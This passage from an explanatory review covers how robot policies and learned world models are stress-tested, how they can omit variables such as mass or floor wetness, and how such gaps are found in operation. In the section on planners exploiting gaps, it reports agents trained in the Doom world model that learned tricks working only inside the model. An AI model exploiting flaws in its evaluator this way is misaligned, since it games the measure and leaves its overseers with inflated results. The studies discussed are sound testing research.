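where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that a vision-language model gives to each answer when asked whether the spill happens in the video. The plausibility term keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise can produce unrealistic videos.

In tests on 100 recorded robot failures, StressDream raised the share that the videos predicted from 54% to 94%. It also predicted failure for some runs that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that some of these runs were risky and succeeded by luck. That is plausible, but a reviewer would still need to know the false alarm rate.

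They then retrained a policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving a tenth of the normal weight to those that StressDream could turn into failures. The policy succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% when every demonstration had equal weight.

StressDream can't find an outcome that the generator never learned to produce. When Seo and colleagues tried to generate a crash with a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, the other car disappeared.

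### Factors that never enter the search

Each of these methods searches a range of possibilities that somebody set in advance.

| Method | What the search can vary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 settings for position, camera, light and color | Friction and weight |
| RoboART | Anything the image generator can draw and the researchers ask for | Changes that the cameras can't see |
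| Goel and colleagues | The object's shape | How slippery its surface is |
| Veo simulator | Scenes that the researchers describe and the generator can draw | Changes that the cameras can't see |
| StressDream | Outcomes described in text | Outcomes nobody described or the generator never learned |

A steel thermos looks the same from outside whether it is full or empty, so RoboART gives both cases the same scores and predicts the same success rate, even if the robot drops every full one. A missing sensor is also hard to discover this way. For example, edited camera images won't show that a warehouse robot needs a microphone to hear a forklift reversing around a corner.

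Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that RoboART can't detect changes such as a different mass with the same appearance, and suggest using a physics simulator for them. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, in which simulated robots throw objects into containers. Objects that look identical can differ up to fourfold in mass, and also in friction and center of mass. Three policies each succeeded less than 3% of the time overall. In one of the easier tasks, giving the policies the object's true physical properties roughly doubled their success. But most attempts failed before the throw, so hidden properties explain only part of the poor results.

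The policy may also respond little to weight even when it is partly visible in the camera image. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) examined the internal representations of seven policies and found that they contained less usable information about mass and friction than about an object's category or material. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but none of the policies it tested did. The limited information about mass is a particular problem for RoboART, whose scores come from the policy's own representation. If that representation barely changes when a glass is full, the score will barely change either, and RoboART will predict that full glasses are safe.

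Engineers can test invisible factors once they know which ones to include. *Alpha* (2026) weakened a robot's grip and gave it outdated sensor readings. These physical faults were the main cause of failure whether a language model or a fixed script planned the robot's actions.

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) took movements from recorded failures, such as dropping a reel, and generated videos of them in new scenes. A failure detector trained with these videos caught 33 of 36 real failures, up from 28 without them. But 69 of the 75 videos used for training repeated the kind of failure in the original recording, so the method mainly helps with problems the team has already seen.

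### Asking a language model for more factors

A language model can suggest factors that the engineers did not list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, tested this with simulated robots that search houses for objects. They gave a language model 15 successful and 15 failed searches, each described by measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the route. The model then proposed factors that might explain the failures and wrote short programs to calculate them. One was the share of the route that the robot must travel before it can see the target:

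blind path ratio = distance before the target is visible ÷ length of the shortest route

If the target comes into view after 8 meters of a 10-meter route, the ratio is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues kept a proposed factor only if success rates differed enough between the third of searches with the lowest values of that factor and the third with the highest. Adding the factor also had to improve on predictions made with only the factors they had already kept.

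The three robot policies in the study had different weaknesses. Retraining each policy on houses that targeted its main weakness worked better than retraining it on random houses or on houses that were merely difficult. This result is better evidence for targeted data than the RoboART experiment, which had no such comparison.

The language model widened the list only by combining measurements the researchers had already chosen. If wet floors caused the failures and nothing recorded wetness, the model might at best find a stand-in, such as whether the robot started in a bathroom. A reviewer could then ask what is different about bathrooms.

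The evidence from Goel and colleagues is also mixed. When a vision-language model chose which points to move, grasping success fell by 76%, compared with 68% when a program picked randomly from the same candidates. But people did much better than the model at finding shapes that stopped the robot from opening a drawer. The model also had trouble with USB connectors, perhaps because few appeared in its training data. It always chose from points on the surface, so it could not have suggested friction.

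A model's open-ended answers can include friction, but the models that Wu and colleagues tested often left out slippery surfaces. A team can therefore ask specifically for factors that the cameras can't see.

If the simulator has no setting for one of these factors, the team can test it directly, for example by having the robot lift a full thermos and an empty one. With only a few trials, the team can reliably detect only large effects. For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, 20 trials with each thermos give about an 80% chance of detecting a 40-percentage-point drop. The same chance of detecting a 10-point drop requires nearly 400 trials with each.

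## Testing learned world models for what they fail to represent

The Veo simulator and StressDream test robot policies inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot will observe after it takes certain actions. Robots also use such networks to plan. A learned world model can omit something that matters, and like a trained policy, it has no list of variables for a reviewer to check.

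### From camera image to plan

Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, use a common design with two parts. An encoder Φ compresses a camera image o into a shorter list of numbers z, called a latent state. A dynamics network f then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action a:

zₜ = Φ(oₜ)

predicted zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

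Engineers train f on recordings of an image, an action and the image that followed. They adjust the network to reduce the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the actual one. Some designs add a decoder, which turns latent states back into images people can view.

To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to that encoding. It can sample many action sequences and refine the best ones, as in the cross-entropy method. It can also use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each action would affect the distance and adjusts all the actions together. Many robots carry out only the first few actions, then take a new picture and plan again.

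### Different situations, same prediction

In a learned world model, a variable is missing when two situations that differ in a way that matters receive the same prediction. The encoder may give a full thermos and an empty one the same latent state because they look alike. Or the latent states may differ, but the dynamics network doesn't use the difference. In both cases, the planner has no basis for handling the two situations differently.

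Training with squared error can also hide a risk, because the model learns to predict the average of the possible futures. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of crossing ice, where that average shows no fall. Suppose a robot in a wet 10-meter corridor reaches the end 70% of the time and falls after 4 meters the other 30%. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 meters. The robot never ends up at 8.2 meters, and the prediction gives the planner no sign that the robot might fall.

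A plan can fail even when the world model isn't missing a variable. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its world model contained the necessary information, but its rule for scoring plans couldn't use it. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking for a related fault by giving a different planner the same model, scoring rule and amount of computation. If the second planner avoids the failure, the first planner's search caused it.

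### Predicting success for actions that fail

Another way to test a world model is to change the robot's actions until the task really fails, and see whether the prediction changes too. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, did this with recordings of successful tasks:

1. They divided each recording into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing.
2. They kept the actions up to a chosen moment and altered what followed. The robot overshot its approach, shook on contact, gripped too weakly, let the object slip, released it too early or tilted its wrist. They made each change at several strengths.
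3. They ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot arm and recorded whether the task succeeded.

The third step was necessary because many of the changes were harmless. In the main test, 484 altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded.

The world model in this test predicts future images and a value, with a higher value meaning that success is more likely. The released version gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5, and further training on the official data didn't help. After that training, the average value was 0.602 for failing sequences and 0.605 for their successful counterparts. The model's values for failing sequences were too high, but the bigger problem is that they were barely different from those for successful ones.

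According to Xu and colleagues, a network can learn to ignore the action because recordings usually show only one action in each situation. It can fit such data perfectly by learning only which situations end well. If the data instead contain the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with one that fails, a network that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 per pair under the usual logarithmic loss. A network that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero, so training now favors using it.

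Their repair, CureWM, follows from this argument. They added 242 failing and 580 successful altered sequences to the 2,000 official recordings, then continued training without changing the network's design.

| Result on altered sequences not used in the repair | Official data only | With CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failing sequences valued above 0.5 | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Average value of failing sequences | 0.602 | 0.300 |
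| Average value of their successful counterparts | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| Successful sequences wrongly predicted to fail | 31.0% | 38.0% |

The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs, and the average across all four was 38%. The value of successful sequences hardly fell, so the model did learn to tell them from failing ones, but it also raised more false alarms. For weak grips, the chance that a random successful sequence received a higher value than a random failing one rose from 45% to 86%, but for shaking on contact it stayed at about 50%, which is chance level.

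Counting only overoptimistic predictions can mislead a reviewer. On another group of tasks, the repaired model gave a high value to just 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successful ones.

The choice of failures mattered too. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered sequences that failed and another on 140 ordinary failures of the robot's policy. The gap in value between success and failure was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of starting from the same situation.

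A second world model predicted images of a real robot arm moving a cup. For 27 of 30 failing sequences, a version trained only on successes predicted an image closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. After repair with CureWM, this number fell to 10. Three people also watched predictions for 15 of these sequences without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they judged that 8 of the unrepaired model's predictions showed success, compared with none of the repaired model's.

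Better predictions didn't make the robots more successful. Across the main simulated tasks, average success was 96.8% with ordinary extra training and 96.6% with CureWM. In a separate kitchen simulation, a robot using one repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 28 before the repair. A team that repairs a model this way should retest the robot.

The problem extends beyond the models in this study. *MiraBench* (2026), which supplied the six kinds of altered action, tested 12 model configurations and found widespread overoptimism. Larger models were not reliably better at following actions, and realistic images were a poor guide to whether a model responded correctly to actions.

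### Failing for the right reason

A world model may predict the right success rate for a policy but the wrong kind of failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in both a reference environment and a world model that generated each new image from the policy's last actions. They compared why the policies failed, at which stage, and which changes to the scene made them fail. The reference environments were two physics simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and a real humanoid robot.

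The RoboTwin tests covered seven world models and five policies on 20 tasks. The model that best compared the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference results, but only 0.05 for the stages at which the policies failed. Rerunning the policies in RoboTwin itself gave correlations of 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for failure stages, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

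In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. One world model predicted rates of 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on these predictions would try to improve the robot's placing when the main problem was its grasping.

The third comparison is the most relevant to missing variables. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps until a single step changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 pairs of settings separated by such a step in each simulator, then remeasured the reference success rates with new trials. The table shows how often the best world model for each type of change correctly predicted which setting in a pair had the higher success rate.

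| What changed | RoboTwin: best world model | RoboTwin: rerun | LIBERO: best world model | LIBERO: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% | 8.9% | 95% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% | 17.5% | 85% |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% | 15.4% | 90% |

The LIBERO scores are very low partly because a prediction of no difference counts as wrong. For example, when a book's angle changed from 40° to 50°, a policy's actual success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles.

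The RoboTwin models also predicted differences that were too small in 95.2% of cases. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. The bottle's angle is visible to the camera, but the models did not predict its effect accurately.

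The tests on the humanoid robot covered the reasons and stages of failure but not these changes to the scene. Different models were most accurate for sweeping trash and for collecting clothes, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

### Unfamiliar objects that vanish

Sometimes a world model can't keep track of an object that the camera shows clearly. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm moved a toy pepper from a cutting board to a pan. The robot used a world model to predict the results of several plans, and a vision-language model chose a plan. The world model had learned from 500 recordings made in the same toy kitchen.

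Chen and colleagues then added objects that the recordings didn't contain, including a box, a kettle and a pressure cooker. In the predicted images, these objects became distorted or disappeared. In one case the cooker vanished from the prediction, so the vision-language model approved a plan that would have hit it. Unfamiliar objects also corrupted predictions about familiar ones. In one scene the world model predicted that a failing plan would pick up the pepper, and in another it erased the pepper.

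Their remedy works while the robot is in use and doesn't require retraining:

1. The world model predicts the result of a safe, familiar movement.
2. A vision-language model compares the first and fifth images and lists the objects that have disappeared or changed unnaturally.
3. An image editor removes those objects from the real camera image.
4. The world model predicts the result of each plan from the edited image.
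5. A program puts the missing objects back into the predicted images at the correct depth, and the vision-language model rejects any plan in which the robot touches them.

Successes rose from 2 in 10 trials to 7, and collisions fell from 4 to 1. A more cautious method, which rejected predictions too far from the training data, also had one collision but never completed the task. Ten trials per method are too few for precise estimates, especially of collisions.

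The method assumes that the unfamiliar objects stay still and that the robot should never touch them. It therefore suits an obstacle such as a cooker better than a door the robot has to push. A reviewer can also use the second step on its own. If the reviewer places a new object in the scene and it vanishes from the predicted images, the model can't be relied on to plan around it.

### Planners that exploit the gaps

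Planners tend to favor plans that look better in the model than they are, including when the model is learned. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*, with an agent that had to dodge fireballs in the video game *Doom*. They trained a world model on 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside it. Some early agents learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, but neither trick worked in the real game.

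Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the monsters in the model never fired, so almost any behavior earned a near-perfect score. In the real game, the agent trained at that setting did worse than one acting at random, which scored 210. More randomness made the model's mistakes harder to exploit, but only trials in the real game could show which setting was best.

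Parthasarathy and colleagues found a similar weakness in planning by gradient descent. Their world model was trained on recordings of experts, but the planner could choose actions that no expert would take. On a block-pushing task, the model's predictions were less accurate for the planner's actions than for the experts'.

They retrained the model in two ways. In the first, they ran the planner's actions in the true simulator and added the real results to the training data. In the second, they slightly altered recorded actions and latent states in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained it to still predict the original outcome. The table gives success rates for an improved form of gradient descent that replanned as it went.

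| Task | Original model | Retrained on real results of its plans | Retrained on altered recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Point maze | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 94% |

Replanning from the robot's real position helped a great deal by itself. When the planner chose all its actions at the start, the original model succeeded only 54%, 24% and 10% of the time.

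The second method worked better and needs no simulator, but it could make a model more likely to miss variables, because it teaches the model that a slightly different action has the same result. This is reasonable for small tremors of the arm, but wrong if a slightly weaker grip makes the robot drop a glass. The first method, like CureWM, records the actual results of the changed actions.

### Rewarding an agent for finding errors

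A program can also search for a world model's errors. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to play *Minecraft* in ways that a world model predicts badly. The agent acts in the real game while the model predicts what the screen will show, and the agent's reward rises with the prediction error. The researchers then retrain the model on the cases the agent found, mixed with ordinary human play. They repeat the process, giving lower priority to cases the model has learned to predict.

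Without constraints, such an agent may cause errors that are of little use for training the model. Güzel and colleagues therefore penalized the agent for straying too far from the behavior of an ordinary, human-like player. When the penalty was weak, the agent learned to swing the camera around wildly. When it was stronger, the agent found combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the ordinary player's games.

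On three tasks outside the original training data, the average error in predicted motion fell from 28.2 to 24.6. A comparison model given the same amount of extra training on the ordinary player's games reached 25.6, so about 70% of the improvement came from more training on fresh play and the rest from the search for errors. The search helped more on 27 of the new action combinations, where motion error was 9.1% lower than in the comparison model. Güzel and colleagues ran each version only once and used only *Minecraft*, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

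PROWL can find factors that the world model leaves out because the agent's reward depends on what happens in the real game. Errors that remain after retraining are worth a reviewer's attention because the result may depend on chance or on something the model can't observe. But the agent can change only its own actions. A robot version could discover that turning quickly spills a drink, but not that a wet floor causes falls, unless the floor happened to be wet during the search.

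### Why tests inside a world model are circular

Testing a policy only inside a world model can't reveal a factor that the model ignores. Suppose engineers train a world model for the tray-carrying robot on data from its first building, where floors are rarely wet, and the data doesn't record wetness. They use the model to compare two policies. The first always takes the short corridor, while the second takes the long one if the robot's sensor detects a wet floor.

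Inside the world model, the sensor never reports a wet floor, because the model generates the readings. Both policies take the short corridor every time and seem equally fast. In the building with wetter floors, the first policy takes nearly four times as long as the second on average. Running a million more tests inside the world model would still show them as equally fast. A second world model trained on the same recordings probably wouldn't reveal the difference either.

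The team has to compare the world model's predictions with outcomes that the model didn't generate. The most informative test is to change one factor in the real world, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether the prediction changes by the same amount as the real outcome.

| Real outcome | Prediction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes by a similar amount | The model represents the factor, at least in this range |
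| Changes | Hardly changes | The model lacks the factor or responds to it too weakly |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model reacts to something irrelevant |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The factor probably doesn't matter under these conditions |

Ten real trips over a wet floor would produce at least one fall 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), compared with only 3% for ten ordinary trips in the first building. Someone therefore has to think of wetting the floor, and that idea has to come from outside the world model, for example from a cleaner or a hazard analysis. The team can use an empty tray and a padded robot so that the falls do no harm.

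A physics simulator provides an independent check only on the factors it contains. If neither it nor the world model represents wet floors, their predictions will agree and both will be wrong. Real trials are also less informative if the team judges success from the same camera images that the world model uses. When Xu and colleagues tested a robot picking up small cubes, they used the gripper's position to tell a held cube from an empty grasp. Similarly, a scale under the tray could detect a spilled drink.

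When two situations have different real outcomes but the model predicts the same outcome for both, the team can compare their latent states. If the latent states differ, more recordings of both situations may be enough to correct the model. If they are the same, the team should compare the camera images. A better encoder might preserve a difference between the images, but if the images match, the robot needs another sensor.

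## Noticing a missing variable in operation and adding it

Even a careful review before deployment will miss some variables, so a team also needs a way to find them once the robot is at work. There are five steps:

1. Notice that outcomes differ from the model's predictions.
2. Decide whether the cause is chance, a wrong value or probability, or a missing variable.
3. Propose variables that could explain the difference.
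4. Test the proposals.
5. Add the right variable and check the revised model.

Programs can help with every step, but most of the methods below still depend on a person for the crucial hint.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

In execution monitoring, a program compares the robot's sensor readings with the model before and after each action. Before the robot picks up a mug, the program checks that the gripper is empty. Afterward, it checks that the robot is holding something, for example by measuring how far the gripper has closed. A robot with this check would stop after dropping a block instead of continuing its plan.

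The program can check only facts that the model contains. If the model has no entry for wetness, the program can't report a wet floor, but it can report that a trip took 61 minutes instead of 1. The team should therefore log more than the model uses, such as the time, the place, the camera images and the result of the previous trip. Patterns in these records may later help the team identify the missing variable.

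Anomaly detection can give an earlier warning, because it looks for sensor readings unlike those in the training data. Dietterich's group trained a program to identify 54 kinds of stream insect. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other bugs, and the program would have assigned each of these to one of its 54 categories. The group tried rejecting low-confidence answers but still misjudged more than 20% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images.

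A separate anomaly detector did better than confidence scores on a simpler test, in which it learned the letters A and B and had to flag C to Z as new. But to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to raise false alarms on 50% of the familiar ones. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 pictures a day and 10 of them show something new. At those rates, the detector would catch nine or ten of the new ones but also raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 53 would be real.

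That result dates from 2017. The failure detector that Santhosh and colleagues trained in 2026 missed only 8% of real robot failures. However, its training covered mostly known kinds of failure, while every letter from C to Z was new to the older detector.

Detection is easier if the team can wait for more data. In change-point detection, a program compares the latest batch of observations with the batch before it. When the tray-carrying robot moves to the building with wetter floors, its falls rise from less than one per 100 trips to about six. Comparing batches of 100 trips would probably reveal the change, but only after several falls.

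Anomaly detectors also miss variables that the sensors don't register, such as a wet floor that looks dry to the camera or a full steel thermos that looks the same as an empty one. They also flag changes that have no effect on the trip, such as a new poster on the wall.

### Telling a missing variable from noise

In this version of the example, the second building has two short corridors of equal length, one beside the kitchen, and a wet floor is still wet on the next trip nine times in ten. Suppose the tray-carrying robot makes 1,000 trips by these corridors and falls 60 times. The team updates the model's fall rate to 6%, so it now gives the correct total number of falls, but the robot's log shows that something is still wrong with the model.

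| Trips | Number | Falls expected at 6% | Actual falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Corridor beside the kitchen | 400 | 24 | 53 |
| Other corridor | 600 | 36 | 7 |
| Next trip in the same corridor after a fall | 60 | 4 | 16 |

Under the Markov assumption, the place and the previous trip make no difference once the state and action are known. In symbols,

P(s′ | s, a, h) = P(s′ | s, a)

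where h is anything else in the log. The table breaks this rule. If the true rate were 6% on every trip, chance would produce 16 or more falls in those 60 trips less than once in 100,000 times.

The team could give each corridor its own fall rate, 13.2% beside the kitchen and 1.2% elsewhere. The robot would then take the long route instead of the kitchen corridor and average 1.83 minutes a trip, slightly less than the 2 minutes for always going the long way. But the model would still predict only about 7 falls in the last row of the table. A fall makes another fall more likely because the floor is probably still wet, and a fixed rate for each corridor can't represent that. Adding a wetness variable and a sensor reduces the average to 1.2 minutes.

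The same comparison helps to separate the possible causes:

| Cause | What the log shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Differences between groups shrink as data accumulates | Keep recording |
| Wrong probability | The model is wrong by a similar factor in every group | Update the probability |
| Wrong value | Errors concern one object or place and end after a new measurement | Measure again |
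| Missing variable | Differences between groups persist, even when the total is right | Look for what differs |

These signs are not conclusive. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons in the log and accepts any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false lead (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), so it should check any promising pattern on new trips. The robot's history can also improve predictions when the model already includes the variable but the sensor measures it poorly, because earlier readings help correct the latest one.

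Some missing variables, such as how full a mug is, may leave no pattern in the log. The team then has to measure something new, for example by weighing the mugs.

An analysis that doesn't account for chance will find too many missing variables. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a simulated agent that can't distinguish red from green, and a program for inferring from the agent's actions which features it can't see. When the agent's actions contained 30% noise, a version of the program without a term for noise inferred blind spots that the agent didn't have. Adding the term made the program's estimates more accurate.

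When outcomes involve no chance, a single contradiction is enough to show that a variable is missing. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learning agent whose reward depends only on the state. If two states look identical to the agent but give different rewards, no reward function of the agent's current variables can fit both. The agent then asks an expert to name a variable that affects the reward.

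### Learning blind spots from corrections

A robot can learn to be careful in certain situations before anyone has identified the missing variable. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) gives the example of a driverless car that can't tell an ambulance from a large white car. A person approves its behavior the many times it drives past large white vehicles, but not the one time it fails to pull over for an ambulance. To the car, these are all the same situation.

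The method, which researchers at MIT and Microsoft developed, comes from Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. They define a blind spot as a situation, as the robot perceives it, in which its chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same. Their program finds blind spots as follows:

1. A person either corrects the robot while it works or demonstrates the task.
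2. The program groups this feedback by what the robot perceived, so one situation may have both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels.
3. A statistical method called Dawid-Skene estimates how reliable the labels are and decides whether each situation is a blind spot.
4. A classifier extends these decisions to situations for which nobody gave feedback.
5. When the robot later meets a probable blind spot, it asks a person what to do.

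A majority vote would not work in step 3 because it would label a situation safe if the car behaved acceptably nine times out of ten. When a person judges the robot's own action, a single "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because the robot's plan may differ from the person's and still be acceptable.

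Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games with a simulated supervisor. In one, a bird flies between pipes, and flying high near a copper pipe loses the agent 100 points. The agent can't tell copper from steel. The table shows the results with a lenient supervisor, who objected only to serious mistakes.

| How the agent learned when to ask | Average reward | How often it asked |
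|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations only | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best, but the agent still did much worse than one that always asked. Demonstrations followed by a review were worse than never asking. The demonstrator flew low near copper pipes from the start, so the data didn't cover the dangerous states the agent later entered.

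Corrections cover those states because the agent acts on its own until someone stops it. On a real robot, this approach depends heavily on the supervisor. The simulated supervisor watched constantly, but the operator in Tempe was watching a video when the car needed correcting.

The method also assumes that blind spots are related to something the robot can perceive. For example, an ambulance may be larger than most white cars, and wet floors may be more common beside the kitchen. The tray-carrying robot could then learn to ask for help in the kitchen corridor, but it would also ask when the floor was dry, and someone would still have to find out what is different about the kitchen.

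### Inferring a missing condition from a teacher's extra steps

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) uses demonstrations to repair the planning model. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver a part from a 3D printer to a worker. The part is hot, so a human teacher applies coolant before delivering it. The robot's model doesn't include temperature, so its best plan is to deliver the part immediately. If the teacher never takes an unnecessary step, the use of coolant is evidence that the model is missing something.

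The program searches for the smallest change that would make sense of the teacher's behavior:

1. It compares the teacher's plan with the cheapest plan in the robot's model. If the teacher's plan costs more, the model is incomplete.
2. It invents an unnamed fact and tries adding it to the preconditions or effects of different actions. It can also assume that the fact was already true at the start.
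3. It keeps a revised model only if the teacher's plan reaches the goal, every step of that plan is necessary, and no cheaper plan exists.
4. It collects all the models that pass with the fewest changes.
5. For a new task, it chooses the plan most likely to succeed across these candidate models.

In one candidate model for the printer example, applying coolant makes the unnamed fact true, and delivery requires it to be true. A person would call this fact "cool", but the program can plan correctly without the name.

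Sharma and colleagues tested the method by removing up to three kinds of fact from complete models of planetary rovers and gold miners. In a later version of the paper, they report that the unrepaired models failed all 134 test tasks, while a version of the search that considered one demonstration at a time solved them all.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because, according to the 2020 version, each test included enough demonstrations for the final plans to succeed on every task. The more informative result is that most searches needed only two to six demonstrations. The removed facts were also ones that the robot's own actions could make true, such as whether a camera was calibrated, whereas a wet floor or a fragile item is part of the situation from the start. Sharma and colleagues included fragile items only in a separate packing simulation, where the repaired model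 led the robot to put a fragile item on top of a sturdy one.

The search gets much slower as more facts go missing. With one missing, the standard search took less than three minutes. With three missing from the rover model, it ran past its eight-hour limit, and the version that handles one demonstration at a time took about seven hours. A faster version, which explored a random fifth of the options at each stage, finished in 53 minutes. On some other problems, though, it missed the correct model and its plans failed.

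Suppose a teacher guides the tray-carrying robot down the short corridor on most days but down the long one when the floor is wet. The search would produce a model in which the short corridor requires some unnamed fact. Without a wetness sensor, the robot couldn't detect whether that fact held on a given day, so its most reliable plan would be to always take the long corridor. To do better, someone has to look at the demonstrations, realize the unnamed fact is that the floor is dry, and install a sensor.

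A teacher with odd habits could mislead the program. If the teacher takes the long corridor to talk to a colleague, the search will add a spurious condition to explain that choice too. The method also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it would represent a 30% risk of falling on a wet floor as a rule against ever crossing one.

### Testing guesses during the task

Xiao and colleagues presented another method, HUME, at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. It uses a language model to guess what the planning model lacks, and the robot checks each guess as it works. For the instruction "Serve me a hot veggie burger at a desk", it works like this:

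1. A language model translates the instruction into a formal goal. There must be an object that is a burger, is veggie, is hot and is at a desk.
2. A program lists the objects and facts in the goal that the planning model lacks.
3. The language model proposes hypotheses to fill these gaps. A hypothesis can be about where an object is, what it is like, or what an action does.
4. Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it. To check for a plate in the fridge, for example, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open. To check the plate's color, it must be holding the plate.
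5. The planner adds a verification action for each hypothesis and a large penalty for relying on one that the robot hasn't checked. The resulting plan does the task and tests the guesses along the way.
6. If a check succeeds, the fact goes into the planning model. If it fails, the language model makes a new guess and the planner starts again from the current state.

In one real trial, the robot had to turn off a living room light. It pressed a switch in another room, went to check the light, found it still on, and went back to press a second switch, which worked. In another trial, a robot had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. The language model guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds. After one press, the robot saw that the timer had gone up by 5 seconds, and it used that figure from then on.

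Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of handling missing knowledge, testing each with a symbolic planner and with a language model as the planner. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Test | Planner | Original model only | Guesses treated as facts | Guesses checked (HUME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | Symbolic | 0% | 42% | 87% |
| Simulated blocks | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
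| Simulated houses | Symbolic | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| Simulated houses | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Symbolic | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| Real home | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

The symbolic planner could only score zero with the original model, because the goals referred to things the model didn't contain. It is fairer to compare checking guesses with treating them as facts. In the real home, checking raised the symbolic planner's successes from 4 in 15 trials to 14. The home contained several similar objects, so a robot that trusted its first guess could easily bring the wrong drink.

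The real-home figures measure how well the robot plans, not how well the whole robot performs. When it failed at a basic skill such as grasping, the researchers let it retry until it succeeded, and when it dropped something, they corrected the situation by hand. All the tests used GPT-4.1, so newer language models may make better first guesses.

### Hazards that the goal never mentions

HUME's guesses start from the goal, so the method would probably not find the wet floor. If someone tells the robot to take a tray to a ward, its model already contains the tray, the ward and both corridors. The program in step 2 finds nothing missing, so the language model has no gap to fill, and the robot sets off down the short corridor.

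A fall might not help HUME either, because it gives the language model a history of what happened but still prompts it only for hypotheses that the goal requires. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction has to name the missing concepts, and suggest that a future version could also analyze failures to find concepts that the goal doesn't mention.

An operator could add "without spilling anything" to the instruction. The instruction would then mention spills, which the planning model doesn't include, and the language model might propose that some floors cause them. That could work well for hazards people already worry about, but someone has to think of spills first. The robot also has to test the idea safely. HUME plans as though every check will succeed and deals with failures afterward, which is fine for looking in a fridge but unsafe for finding out whether a floor is slippery.

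Domain concretization assumes the opposite, that the missing fact is not part of the goal. It can find a hazard like the hot part, since the instruction was only to deliver the part. The evidence comes from the teacher's extra step, so the teacher has to know about the hazard and act on it. HUME is therefore better for finding what a robot needs to complete an unfamiliar task, and demonstrations or corrections are better for hazards that people avoid without mentioning. If nobody knows about a hazard, the team has to rely on patterns in the robot's log.

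### What an unaware robot can be sure of learning

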